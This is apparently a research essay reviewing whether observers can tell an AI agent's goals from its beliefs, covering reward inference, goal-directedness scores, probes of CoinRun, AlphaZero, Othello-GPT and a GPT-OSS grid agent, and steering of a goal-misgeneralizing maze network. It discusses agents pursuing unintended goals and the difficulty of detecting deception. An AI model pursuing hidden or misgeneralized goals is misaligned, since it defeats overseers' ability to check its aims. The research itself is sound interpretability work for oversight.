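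They also conjecture that the split people would consider reasonable for a human takes longer to describe than the fixed routine, because it has to spell out our biases, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. I find this step the least secure, at least for artificial agents. The shortest description of a chess engine's moves may well be its search program together with the rule that winning is good. Even then, the reasonable split would only tie with the fixed routine and the sign-flipped version, so simplicity still would not pick it out.

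The choice matters to anyone who acts on the inferred reward. For any policy an assistant adopts, some reward function compatible with the human's behaviour makes the assistant's shortfall at least half the worst possible. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People presumably share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants.

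### When the goal is known

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculated how well an observer who knows an agent's goal but is unsure of its beliefs could predict its behaviour in a new setting. They assume that the agent maximises a known utility and that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions were accurate in training.

Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. Each patient's blood pressure is at level 0 or level 1, and 40% of patients are at level 1. All patients at level 1 do well on A, and half of them do well on B. Now a second drug puts every patient at level 1. The AI has never seen how the other 60% respond at that level, so it could believe that A works for anywhere between 40% and 100% of all patients, and B for between 20% and 80%. The difference it expects between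 A's success rate and B's could therefore be anywhere from −40 to 80 percentage points. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit the training data equally well. In one, A works for 80% of patients and B for 20%, while in the other, A works for 40% and B for 80%.

To rule out B, the observer would need the lowest possible advantage of A over B to be above zero. Bellot and colleagues recalculated these lower limits under other assumptions:

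| What the observer can assume | Lowest advantage of A over B | Lowest advantage of B over A |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs in training, known utility, everyone now at level 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The same, but beliefs only approximately accurate | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| 90% of patients now at level 1, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| The AI pursues its own notion of health, which is met at least 90% of the time when the measured one is | −0.64 | −0.82 |
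| The AI's notion of health may be unrelated to the measured one | −1 | −1 |

An advantage of −1 is the lowest possible, so in the last row the behaviour gives no information about what the AI will do. Observing the AI in more environments narrows the range, and so does knowing which variables affect which. If the observer and the AI know only that something about the patients has changed, the observer cannot rule out any decision, whatever the training data.

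A stronger result is possible if the experimenter can set the agent's goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that takes a goal as an input and performs reasonably well at a wide range of them. They give it goals of the form "achieve either this or that". Whichever option the agent goes for is the one it treats as more achievable, and enough such choices reveal the probabilities of its environment. For an agent that can handle sequences of up to n goals and fails at most a fraction δ more often than the best possible agent, the error in each probability P is at most

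√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

That is 0.1 for P = 0.5, n = 51 and no failures. The method recovers nothing from an agent that can only pursue immediate outcomes.

Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older ones. Planning derives behaviour from a goal and a world model, and inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from behaviour and a world model. With AI systems, we often know only the behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes this point about deception, which depends on both what a model believes and what it intends. We can safely assume that a dog wants unattended food and infer from its actions whether it has noticed any, but we can't assume a language model's goals as safely. Writing a goal into the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model pursues it.

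### Scoring goal-directedness

A more modest aim is to measure how well a proposed goal predicts behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, do this with a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. They take all the policies that pursue cheese with some degree of competence and are otherwise as random as possible, find the one that best predicts the mouse, and compare it with guessing:

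0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores ln 2, or 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, which is an example of Armstrong and Mindermann's minus sign. MacDermott and colleagues note that we could give such a mouse a negative score, but only by assuming that it is competent. The score also depends on what we measure. Any mouse with a fixed rule gets the maximum score for the "goal" of making the moves it makes, and in training, an agent that runs past the coin when the coin is moved would have scored just as well for seeking the coin. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that studying the mechanism inside the network might solve both problems, though they considered such methods immature.

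False beliefs can also make behaviour misleading. A mouse that runs to an empty arm of a maze because it expects cheese there will score badly on a test of whether it seeks cheese. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses this by comparing a model's actions with its internal beliefs as well as with the facts, but the researcher then has to extract those beliefs from inside the network.

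### What there would be to find inside

Three networks could all give the left door a score of 1 and the right door 0.5. The first holds the probabilities 1/2 and 1/2 in some units and the utilities 2 and 1 in others, and multiplies them. The second does the same with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 and utilities of 1.5 and 1.5. The third has weights that turn the smell at each door directly into the final score. A researcher who found the right units could tell the first two networks apart, although they behave identically. The third has no separate probability or utility to find, because it contains only the product.

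Looking inside the network helps only if it stores the two factors separately before combining them. Even then, the researcher has to work out which is which, for instance with the two-by-two test, because a unit whose activation lies between 0 and 1 doesn't necessarily represent a probability. Separate storage seems most likely in agents whose aims and surroundings varied independently during training, because it lets them reuse the same knowledge for each aim.

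### Reading tasks from raw weights

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that networks contain goals to find. They trained up to 1,000 linear neural networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points into two groups that a straight line could separate, but the points came from different distributions. They then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned, and neither kind did better than chance. They acknowledge that their choice of classifier might explain the failure, but conclude that "goals are not directly encoded".

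I don't think the experiment supports this. The networks were classifiers, not agents. Their outputs didn't affect their later inputs, and they had no outcome to bring about, so the "goal" was just the sorting task they were trained on.

The result doesn't show that the weights lack information about the task, either. A network's weights fix its output for every input. If the two tasks call for different outputs, you can find out which one a network has learned by running it on a few points from each, so the information was in the weights and the classifier failed to extract it. If the same line solves both tasks, the networks may not differ in any way that matters, and no method should be able to tell them apart.

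A classifier might fail to extract it because separately trained networks can do the same job with very different lists of weights. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections, for example, changes the list but not what the network does. 1,000 examples may be too few to learn what those networks have in common. Activations can differ between networks for the same reason, but researchers usually fit a probe to one network's activations over many inputs, and each unit keeps its role across those inputs. Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera's work, which Rajcic and Søgaard were criticising, also used activations.

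Their experiment does illustrate what philosophers call *multiple realisability*, the possibility that different systems pursue the same goal through different mechanisms. This is a good reason not to expect a probe for "wants cheese" to transfer from one agent to another, but it doesn't prevent a researcher from finding the mechanism in one agent. Similarly, a programmer can read the date stored in either of two programs even if they use different formats.

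Rajcic and Søgaard have a better argument that doesn't depend on the experiment. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something yellow, and whether it wants to eat the cheese now or just to have it. Each question calls for a new test, such as replacing the cheese with a yellow block, and there will always be more questions than tests. They infer that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. I would conclude only that a researcher can establish that a mouse pursues cheese rather than water or yellow blocks, but not that it pursues cheese and nothing more specific.

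## Why are percepts easier to map, and what do the maps say about goals?

A researcher who trains a probe to read the cheese's position from a mouse's network knows the correct answer for every maze because they put the cheese there. To find the mouse's goal in the same way, they would need examples of the mouse pursuing different goals, but they can't place a goal in the maze the way they place the cheese.

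Steven Byrnes made this point while discussing a proposal to control an AI system by finding concepts in its world model and setting by hand how much it values each one. He expected the system's own intentions to be especially hard to find, because finding them takes more than presenting some input and seeing which neurons respond. The difference is one of degree, since experimenters can also change an agent's aim, through thirst or a written instruction. But they then have to check from the agent's behaviour that its aim changed, whereas they can tell where the cheese is from the picture alone.

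Byrnes has also written about a "first-person problem" in training a system rather than reading it, and has at times used that name for both difficulties. Suppose developers want a system to dislike deceiving people. They could show it videos and mark the moments when Alice deceives Bob. The system might learn to recognise deception and even to rate it as bad, but "Alice is deceiving Bob" is a different thought from "I am about to deceive Bob", and a preference about one may not carry over to the other. The developers could instead let the system act and label its own actions. Byrnes considers this risky because some of the actions may do harm and the labels can't distinguish being dishonest from being caught. Even if developers gave a system exactly the preferences they wanted, they might still be unable to find those preferences in its activations.

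### Coins and saws in CoinRun

CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs and jumps past saws, enemies and lava pits to reach a coin at the end of a randomly generated level. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a network to play it from single 64-by-64-pixel images. The trained network failed about one level in 200. Since the coin was the only source of reward, the network's value head estimated the chance of finishing the level, with a small discount for delay.

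The researchers used the value head to find out which objects the network detected. For each picture, they divided the value estimate among the activations of one layer with the formula

∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα ⊙ a

Here a is the list of activations, F is the part of the network between that layer and the value head, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The calculation raises all the activations together from zero to their actual levels and adds up each one's contribution to the resulting change in value. The contributions therefore sum to F(a) − F(0). If the estimate is 0.6 with every activation at zero and 0.9 for the actual picture, the contributions sum to 0.3. That might be +0.4 from activations around a coin and −0.1 from activations around a saw. A second algorithm grouped channels that tended to contribute together, and the researchers named each group based on the pictures that activated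 it most. Some groups responded to coins, others to saws or to enemies moving left. Hilton and colleagues describe positive contributions as "good news" and negative ones as "bad news".

These features were sometimes wrong about the scene. In one frame, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching player for a saw.

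Hilton and colleagues then tried to blind the agent to saws. If v is the direction in activation space that responds to saws, multiplying the activations by I − vvᵀ/‖v‖² removes only their component along v. The researchers built this step into the next layer's weights and tested the agent on 10,000 levels. Collisions with saws ended 12.76% of levels, up from 0.37%, while failures from other causes hardly changed. A similar edit for enemies moving left raised the failures they caused from 0.16% to 4.69%. The unedited agent hit saws in 32.2% of levels when the researchers made the saws invisible, so the edited network evidently still had other ways to detect them.

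Calling the agent "blind" is an interpretation, because an agent that still detected saws but no longer tended to avoid them would also run into them. To tell the two apart, the researchers would need a version of the game in which touching a saw is sometimes rewarded. An agent that had lost only its aversion could learn to seek out the saws there, but a blind agent couldn't find them. In CoinRun itself, saws were only something to avoid, so the feature may be one of Millikan's pushmi-pullyu states, which describe the world and direct action at the same time.

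The "good news" label has a similar problem. The coin and a long wall always stood at the end of the level. Hilton and colleagues point out that if the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, with much the same result. Both versions describe only what predicts success. For an agent that had learned to run right and ignore the coin, seeing the coin would be equally good news, because it would mean the end was near.

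The share of interpretable features also rose with the variety of training levels. Two researchers judged an average of 20% of features to be interpretable after training on 100 fixed levels, and 84% after training on 100,000. Hilton and colleagues propose that interpretable features tend to form for whatever varies during training, but call this highly unproven. If it is right, the CoinRun agent may well have no separate feature for its goal, because what earned reward never changed.

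### Chess concepts and an Othello board

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its network outputs move probabilities and an expected result, which a search procedure then uses to choose a move. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed the network for more than a hundred human chess concepts. They define a concept as any function of the network's input, such as one that equals 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. A program can therefore label any number of positions. For concepts that take a range of values, they score the probe with

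r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the correct label for a position, ĉ is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average label. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

This formula shows the problem with probing for goals. Suppose AlphaZero's goal is to win. It has that goal in every position, so c always equals c̄, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined. The probe has no variation to learn from, even if the network represents the goal somewhere.

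McGrath and colleagues could read many concepts from the activations, including whether the player could capture the opponent's queen and whether the opponent threatened checkmate. Some of these concepts mix fact with valuation. The "threats" score, from the conventional chess engine Stockfish, combines which threats exist with how much each matters. If a probe predicts this score badly, AlphaZero may be missing the threats or weighing them differently from Stockfish. The result can also depend on the layer, since some concepts were easiest to read in early layers and much harder to read later. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, found a different pattern when AlphaZero played the board game Hex, with short-term endgame concepts clearest in the final layers and long-term ones in the middle.

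A network can also have an accurate map of a game without being trained to win it. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million transcripts of the board game Othello in which every move was legal but random. Its only task was to predict a legal next move, and its predictions were illegal 0.01% of the time. Although the model never saw a board, a nonlinear probe could classify each square as black, white or empty from its activations, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. The researchers then edited the activations until the probe classified a disc as the opposite colour, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new board.

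Li and colleagues' linear probes, which use only weighted sums, never got below 20% error. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the choice of labels caused this error. When they asked whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, a linear probe was right up to 99.6% of the time, compared with about 75% for black and white. The network had stored the board as "mine" and "yours". This is still a percept rather than a sign that the model wants to win, because the model predicts moves for both sides and the same disc switches from "mine" to "yours" every turn.

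### A language model in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues used such maps to ask whether an agent pursues a goal. Their agent was GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight language model. They gave it square grids written as text, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, with one token per cell. "#" stood for a wall, "A" for the agent's position and "G" for the goal. The prompt told the model to get from A to G in as few steps as possible and to answer with a single move up, down, left or right. After each move, the model received the updated grid.

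On 7-by-7 grids, 97.3% of the model's moves were optimal, meaning they lay on a shortest route. On 15-by-15 grids, 78.7% were. Rotating or reflecting the grids, or swapping A and G, made no significant difference, so the model was not just following a habit such as moving right.

Arghal and colleagues recorded activations at three tokens just before the model starts to reason. They trained a probe to use these activations and a square's coordinates to classify the square as agent, goal, wall or open space. Running the probe on every square produces a map. A nonlinear probe got about 70% of squares right overall and 75.7% on 11-by-11 grids, where a linear probe got 39.1%. The researchers conclude that the model encodes its surroundings nonlinearly.

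The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because the linear probe couldn't locate G even if the network stored its position in the simplest linear form. The probe receives the activations and the coordinates side by side and adds their weighted contributions, so moving one square to the right changes the score for "goal" by the same amount in every grid, wherever G is. The Othello probes avoided this problem by having separate weights for each square. The labels may also be wrong, as they were in Othello. The model might, for instance, store where G lies relative to the agent rather than its row and column.

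### Does finding the goal square reveal a goal?

The nonlinear probe's recall, the share of true squares it labelled correctly, was between 83% and 99% for goal squares, depending on grid size, and between 72% and 100% for the agent's squares. Recall for walls was lower. These results don't show that the model keeps track of the goal square because it is trying to get there.

Some of this pattern comes from how the researchers trained the probe. Each grid has only one G among as many as 225 squares, so they duplicated examples of the rarer classes until all classes were equally common. Training on such data penalises a probe much more for missing the goal than for labelling the squares around it as goals too. The probe labelled several squares around G as goals, so its precision, the share of those labels that were correct, was low. Probes trained for a single grid size had higher precision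 but, on the larger grids, substantially lower recall. The probe still found G's approximate location, since the square it rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from G, even on the largest grids.

Walls are also harder to record. In an 11-by-11 grid with a wall around the edge, G can be in any of 81 squares, which takes about 6 bits to specify, while specifying which of those squares are walls can take dozens of bits. Lower recall for walls therefore doesn't show that the model gives priority to its goal, especially since walls also affect the route.

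The probe located A, the agent's own square, about as reliably as G, although the agent was not trying to reach A, so reliable decoding doesn't show that a square is the agent's target. Both letters appear once in the grid, and the prompt defines both as important. The prompt also told the model to go to G every time, so the probe could not distinguish a state that tracks the letter G from one that tracks the agent's target.

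Researchers could use the two-by-two test to separate percepts from goals. They would put two letters, say G and H, in every grid and vary which one the instruction names. Only a goal representation should change with the instruction, and copying it from a run that names G into a run that names H should send the agent to G.

### How reward shapes the map

If training keeps only the percepts that matter for reward, a map of them could still show at least what the agent's training rewarded. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, tested when this holds in a small artificial environment. Each image had a predictable moving background and a corner patch that changed at random between two values. An action earned reward if it matched the patch. Pendharkar trained the same image-processing network in several ways and probed each version for the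 patch.

A network trained to predict its own next activations didn't keep the patch, and the probe was right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the training also used reward labels, the probe was right 100% of the time, and the network dropped patches that had no effect on reward. A network trained to reconstruct the whole image kept every patch, whether or not it affected reward. Even with reward labels on only 2% of the steps, the probe was right 77% of the time.

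We can infer something about reward from a map's contents only if we know how the network was trained. GPT-OSS-20B learned from text of many kinds, so we can't trace its record of G to a reward for reaching squares marked G. Even in Pendharkar's environment, we can infer from the percept only that the patch mattered. It would have mattered just as much if the opposite action had earned the reward, but an agent trained that way would behave in the opposite way.

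Two networks can also succeed at the same task with the same reward but organise their maps differently. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained two networks on a maze with six left-or-right choices. One learned with DQN, which estimates the value of each action, and the other with PPO, which directly adjusts the probability of each action. The DQN network had similar activations in places that play the same role in the maze, such as matching dead ends. The PPO network had similar activations in places where the best move was the same. Only 5% of the pairs of places that shared a best move also played the same role, so the two groupings are very different.

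A third method, which collects data as PPO does but learns values as DQN does, produced the same grouping as DQN. This suggests that the grouping depends on what the network learns to output rather than on how it gathers experience. A researcher who compared only the maps might conclude that the DQN and PPO agents had different goals, even though both had learned to reach the same place in the same maze.

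### Decoding plans and patching the map

Arghal and colleagues also looked for plans in the agent's activations. They trained a second model on 3,000 of the agent's runs to predict its next ten moves all at once, so that the predictor couldn't guess each move from the one before. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time from activations recorded before the agent reasoned and 66.5% from those recorded afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. It got the first five moves right 7.3% of the time from the earlier activations, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. For sequences this long, the earlier activations were more informative than the later ones. The map also became less accurate during reasoning, falling from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the agent's focus from the wider scene to the next move.

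A plan decoder could beat random guessing even if the model had stored no route, because real routes are not random. An agent that has just moved right will often move right again. The activations also contain rough positions for A and G, so a decoder could learn that when G is above and to the right of A, the next moves are mostly up and right. Larger decoders should perform better if the decoder is working out the route itself, but the researchers found no consistent advantage. However, even a small decoder could learn a rule this simple. Better evidence would come from changing the supposed plan and seeing whether the agent's moves change to match, as researchers have done in networks that play the box-pushing game Sokoban.

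Arghal and colleagues tried to change the map by activation patching. They made pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of A or G, chosen so that no move was optimal in both. They copied activations from one run into the other at layer 7, 15 or 23. In 456 attempts, the model's move never changed. It did change when they copied activations at all layers at once, for either the grid tokens or the last token before the answer.

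We learn little from the successful patches, because replacing the grid's tokens in every layer is close to showing the model the other grid, and replacing everything at the last token copies a decision the model has already made. The failed patches are also inconclusive. In Othello-GPT, Li and colleagues had to edit one layer and every layer after it, because later layers partly restored the original board from unedited information. GPT-OSS-20B may use its map in a similarly distributed way. So far, there is no direct evidence that the map decoded by the probe guides the agent's moves. Even if a patch made the agent head for a different square, it would have done so by changing where the agent takes G to be, which is a percept.

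### Judging moves against the decoded map

Arghal and colleagues also compared the agent's moves with what it seems to believe. For each move, they decoded a map, took the most probable squares for A and G, and calculated the best moves on that map. They then counted how many of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid would have been optimal on the decoded one.

| Grid size | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map |
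|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

The last column averages 57.9%. Arghal and colleagues take this to mean that many of the agent's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but the figure may overstate the case. The agent has four possible moves, of which one or two are often optimal, so a fair number of its mistakes would match even an unrelated map by chance. The paper doesn't report how many.

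The decoded map also predicts the agent's moves less well than the true grid does, at every grid size. An accurate record of the agent's beliefs should predict the moves better, at least where those beliefs are wrong. On 15-by-15 grids, about 13 in every 100 moves were optimal only on the decoded map, and about 13 were optimal only on the true grid. On 7-by-7 grids, the figures were about 1 and 9. So when the two differ on a small grid, the probe is usually wrong, and the agent evidently had information that the probe missed.

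Arghal and colleagues suggest that choosing a single square for A and G discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed several candidate squares, the decoded maps fitted more of the agent's moves than the true grid did. But allowing more candidates generally makes more moves count as correct, so we would expect a better fit even if the extra squares had nothing to do with the agent's beliefs.

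A larger limitation is that the method assumes the agent's goal and tests only its beliefs. "Optimal on the decoded map" means optimal for an agent that wants to reach G by the shortest route. Suppose G is to the right of the agent and the agent moves up. If the probe places G above the agent, the method counts the move as a reasonable step based on a false belief. But the move would also make sense for an agent that knew where G was and wanted something else further up. As with the two mice and the two doors, either a difference in beliefs or a difference in aims could explain the behaviour. The assumption is reasonable here because the agent usually moves towards the square named in the prompt, but an overseer most needs to tell beliefs from goals in models for which the assumption may not hold.

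### Keys that open nothing

One of the study's experiments shows how hard it is to tell a false belief from a different aim. Arghal and colleagues added a key and a locked door to some grids. When the door blocked the way to G, the agent fetched the key and reached G every time. They then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of the agent's non-optimal moves were towards it. In an open grid, up to half of all moves would be towards the key by chance. In other grids, two equally short routes led to G, and one passed a useless key. The agent picked up that key in 67.3% of runs.

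Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and that the prompt doesn't always suppress this association. If so, the agent has something like a second aim. But the prompt also included a long explanation that keys open doors and that the agent must fetch the key first, along with an example grid containing both. An agent that wanted only to reach G might go for the key because it wrongly believed there was a door or that it needed the key anyway.

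The map probe couldn't settle this, because its categories didn't include keys or doors. Researchers could add them and check whether the agent's activations indicate a door in the runs where it goes for the key. They could also state in the prompt that the grid has no doors and that keys do nothing. If the detours stopped, a false belief would be the more likely explanation. If they continued even though the probe showed that the model represented the grid as having no door, it would be more reasonable to say that the agent was pursuing the key.

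## Are the maze agent's "cheese channels" a goal or a sighting of the cheese?

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that controls a mouse in a maze. They reported that eleven of its channels, whose activations are high where the cheese is, represent one of the network's goals. The work first appeared as a blog post, where a reader asked why such a channel should count as a motivation to get the cheese rather than a belief about where it is. Most of the study's own experiments favour calling it a belief.

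### A mouse that sometimes ignores the cheese

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained the network for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a paper on agents that pursue the wrong thing outside training. It has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image and so preserve where things are. At each step the network receives a 64-by-64-pixel picture of the maze, with no memory of earlier steps, and moves the mouse up, down, left or right or keeps it in place. The mouse starts at the bottom left. In training, reaching the cheese earned 10 points and ended the run, and the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right.

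Langosco and colleagues trained 15 of these networks, each with a different size of block. When the cheese was always in the corner square during training, the mouse learned to go to the corner and ignored cheese anywhere else. Mini and colleagues chose the network trained with a five-by-five block, which is less predictable. When the cheese is placed at random, the mouse goes to the cheese in some mazes and towards the corner in others, and occasionally it settles in a dead end away from both.

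Mini and colleagues ran the mouse through 10,000 random mazes to find out what the choice depends on. They kept only mazes with a *decision square*, where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate, and left out those with cheese in the top-right block. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 runs, so always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A regression on three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to get the cheese when the cheese was closer to the corner, fewer steps from the decision square, or closer to that square in a straight line.

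Straight-line distance shouldn't matter to a mouse that has to walk around walls. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it, and that the network has several context-dependent goals. The evidence that straight-line distance matters is thin, since the regression is still 81.7% accurate without it. The cheese's distance from the corner matters much more, and leaving it out lowers accuracy to 75.9%.

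These statistics would also fit a mouse that has one aim but often fails to perceive the cheese. Cheese never appeared far from the corner in training, so the network might not register cheese in other parts of the maze. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior*, a 2024 study of the same network, makes this unlikely. In mazes without inner walls, adding cheese changed the mouse's moves only in the area around the cheese. But probes could detect whether the maze contained cheese, wherever the cheese and the mouse were. Their accuracy was 100% in most layers and about 90% at the output that chooses the move. The network therefore registers distant cheese but mostly doesn't act on it.

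### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The cheese channels are about halfway through the network, in a layer with 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around a maze and picked out by eye the channels whose high activations moved with it. In channel 55, the one they studied most, activations are positive at the cheese and slightly negative elsewhere.

Earlier layers seem to have no channels this specific to the cheese. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, looked at the first layer and one layer in the next block, and found no channel that responded only to the cheese. The probes in *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* needed more than 100 activations to detect cheese reliably near the start of the network, but only one in the layer with the cheese channels.

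Mini and colleagues used activation patching, which they call resampling, to test how the rest of the network uses these channels. They replaced the activations of the eleven channels with those from a second maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the replacement should make no difference when the second maze has different walls but cheese in the same place. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most likely move at the decision square in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place, and in 40% when it was somewhere else.

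A broader measure gave a weaker result. The researchers averaged the change in the mouse's move probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

So replacing the cheese channels still had about 70% of its effect when the cheese hadn't moved. The original blog post, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, describes this result as a little weaker than expected and notes that an average like this can hide large changes at a few important squares. The channels probably carry some information besides the cheese's position.

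The hypothesis behind this test was that the eleven channels depend only on the position of the cheese in the picture, which is almost a definition of a percept. A clearer success would therefore be stronger evidence that the channels record where the cheese is, but it would not be separate evidence that they contain a desire for it.

### Forging a piece of cheese

If channel 55 records where the cheese is, writing a false location into it should send the mouse to the wrong place. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in the channel to +5.5, a value they had tuned on one maze. The mouse often went to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation and ignored the real cheese.

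To measure this across many mazes, they removed the cheese and scored each target square by

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

where t is the number of moves on the shortest path to the target and each p is the probability that the mouse makes the right move at that step. In 13-by-13 mazes, the score averaged 0.647 over all squares when they edited channel 55 alone, and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. These are averages per move, not success rates. If a target ten moves away had a score of 0.647, the mouse would walk straight to it about 1.3% of the time, and with a score of 0.695 about 2.6% of the time. In practice, the edits worked well for targets near the mouse's usual route to the corner and poorly for those far from it.

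Real cheese on the target square drew the mouse more strongly than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they didn't find. The result is also consistent with the edits reproducing only part of how the network normally represents cheese it sees. The mouse also treated the simulated cheese much like real cheese, often ignoring it when it was far from the corner.

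### Subtracting the sight of cheese

The *cheese vector* changes the whole layer at once. It is a steering vector calculated as

v = A(maze with cheese) − A(same maze without cheese)

where A is the list of all 32,768 activations when the mouse is on its starting square. The researchers subtracted v from the activations at every step of a run. In 100 mazes, this greatly lowered the probability that the mouse would turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Mini and colleagues describe v as weakening the pursuit of cheese.

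When the mouse is on its starting square, subtracting v from A(maze with cheese) gives A(same maze without cheese), so the later layers receive exactly what they would if the cheese were not in the picture. Alex Turner, who supervised the project, points out that this no longer holds once the mouse has moved. But each activation at this depth depends on only part of the picture. If that part includes neither the starting square nor the mouse's new position, subtracting v still gives exactly the no-cheese value.

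The original post credits Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, with the idea that the vector blinds the mouse to cheese in one place. If so, a vector from one maze should work in another only if the cheese is in nearly the same position. It did work when the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, and usually not otherwise. A vector that made the mouse want cheese less should have worked wherever the cheese was. Grietzer's idea also explains why adding v had no effect on this network, since the mouse could already see the cheese.

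In some mazes, subtracting the vector led to the same behaviour as removing the cheese, but in a few it did not. In an appendix, Mini and colleagues write that subtraction "probably removes the ability to see cheese" at a location. So they accept the perceptual reading of their vector, though the main text describes their edits as using the network's "internal motivational API", meaning a set of controls for its motives.

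Turner compares the technique to recording someone's brain activity while they watch television, with and without the smell of a donut, and later adding the difference to their brain activity at work. The recordings differ in whether there was a donut to smell, so the most direct effect would be that the person smells a donut at work. They might also want to eat more donuts, as Turner imagines.

### Does the corner vector change a goal?

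The mouse's attraction to the corner looks more like a goal, because it doesn't depend on seeing an object there. Trim and Grayston removed the cheese from one maze and found that the mouse still moved up, towards the corner, with probability above 80%. But the corner is not a fixed destination. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* found that in a maze with no inner walls and no cheese, the mouse clearly preferred the top right only near the edges, and showed no consistent direction in the middle. The mouse may have learned local habits of turning up and right.

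Turner computed a *top-right vector* by taking the activations for a copy of a maze in which a corridor reached further into the top-right corner and subtracting the activations for the original maze, again with the mouse on its starting square. Adding this vector made the mouse go further into the corner in many mazes, including some where it normally stopped in a dead end. Subtracting it had almost no effect. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced the effects of both changes.

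Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner, and that the vector raises this priority. But the two mazes have different walls, so the vector might instead make the network register an open corridor at the top right. This would explain why subtracting the vector fails, since the original maze has no corridor there to remove. Adding cheese would fail for the opposite reason, that the mouse can already see it. Turner lists both failures as unexplained.

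How the vector transfers between mazes also suggests that it carries information about a place. When Turner added a small maze's vector in a larger maze, the mouse went to the middle of the larger maze. The network sees small mazes with padding around them, so the small maze's top-right corner may well have been near the middle of the picture. If the vector had raised the priority of the top-right corner, the mouse should have gone to that corner of the larger maze. But in another pair of mazes, the vector acted more like a push up and then right, so it may carry other information too.

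### The argument over channel 55

A reader who commented on the original post questioned the word "motivation". The reader argued that when the cheese moves, the agent's model of where the cheese is should change rather than its goal, and channel 55 does change.

Turner replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the part of the network's computation that draws the mouse to a location, which tracks the cheese if there is any. On this definition, changing the mouse's belief about where the cheese is also changes its motivation. Turner added that any motivation must eventually reduce to parts that aren't motivational, so looking for it in each part separately will never find it.

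This reply draws on *shard theory*, which describes a trained agent as a collection of "contextually activated decision influences", or shards. In Turner and Quintin Pope's example, a baby gets juice, finds it rewarding and develops a "juice-shard", which makes the baby reach for juice in similar situations. An agent can acquire several shards that are active in different circumstances and compete to determine its next move. On this view, the maze network would have one shard for cheese and another for the corner.

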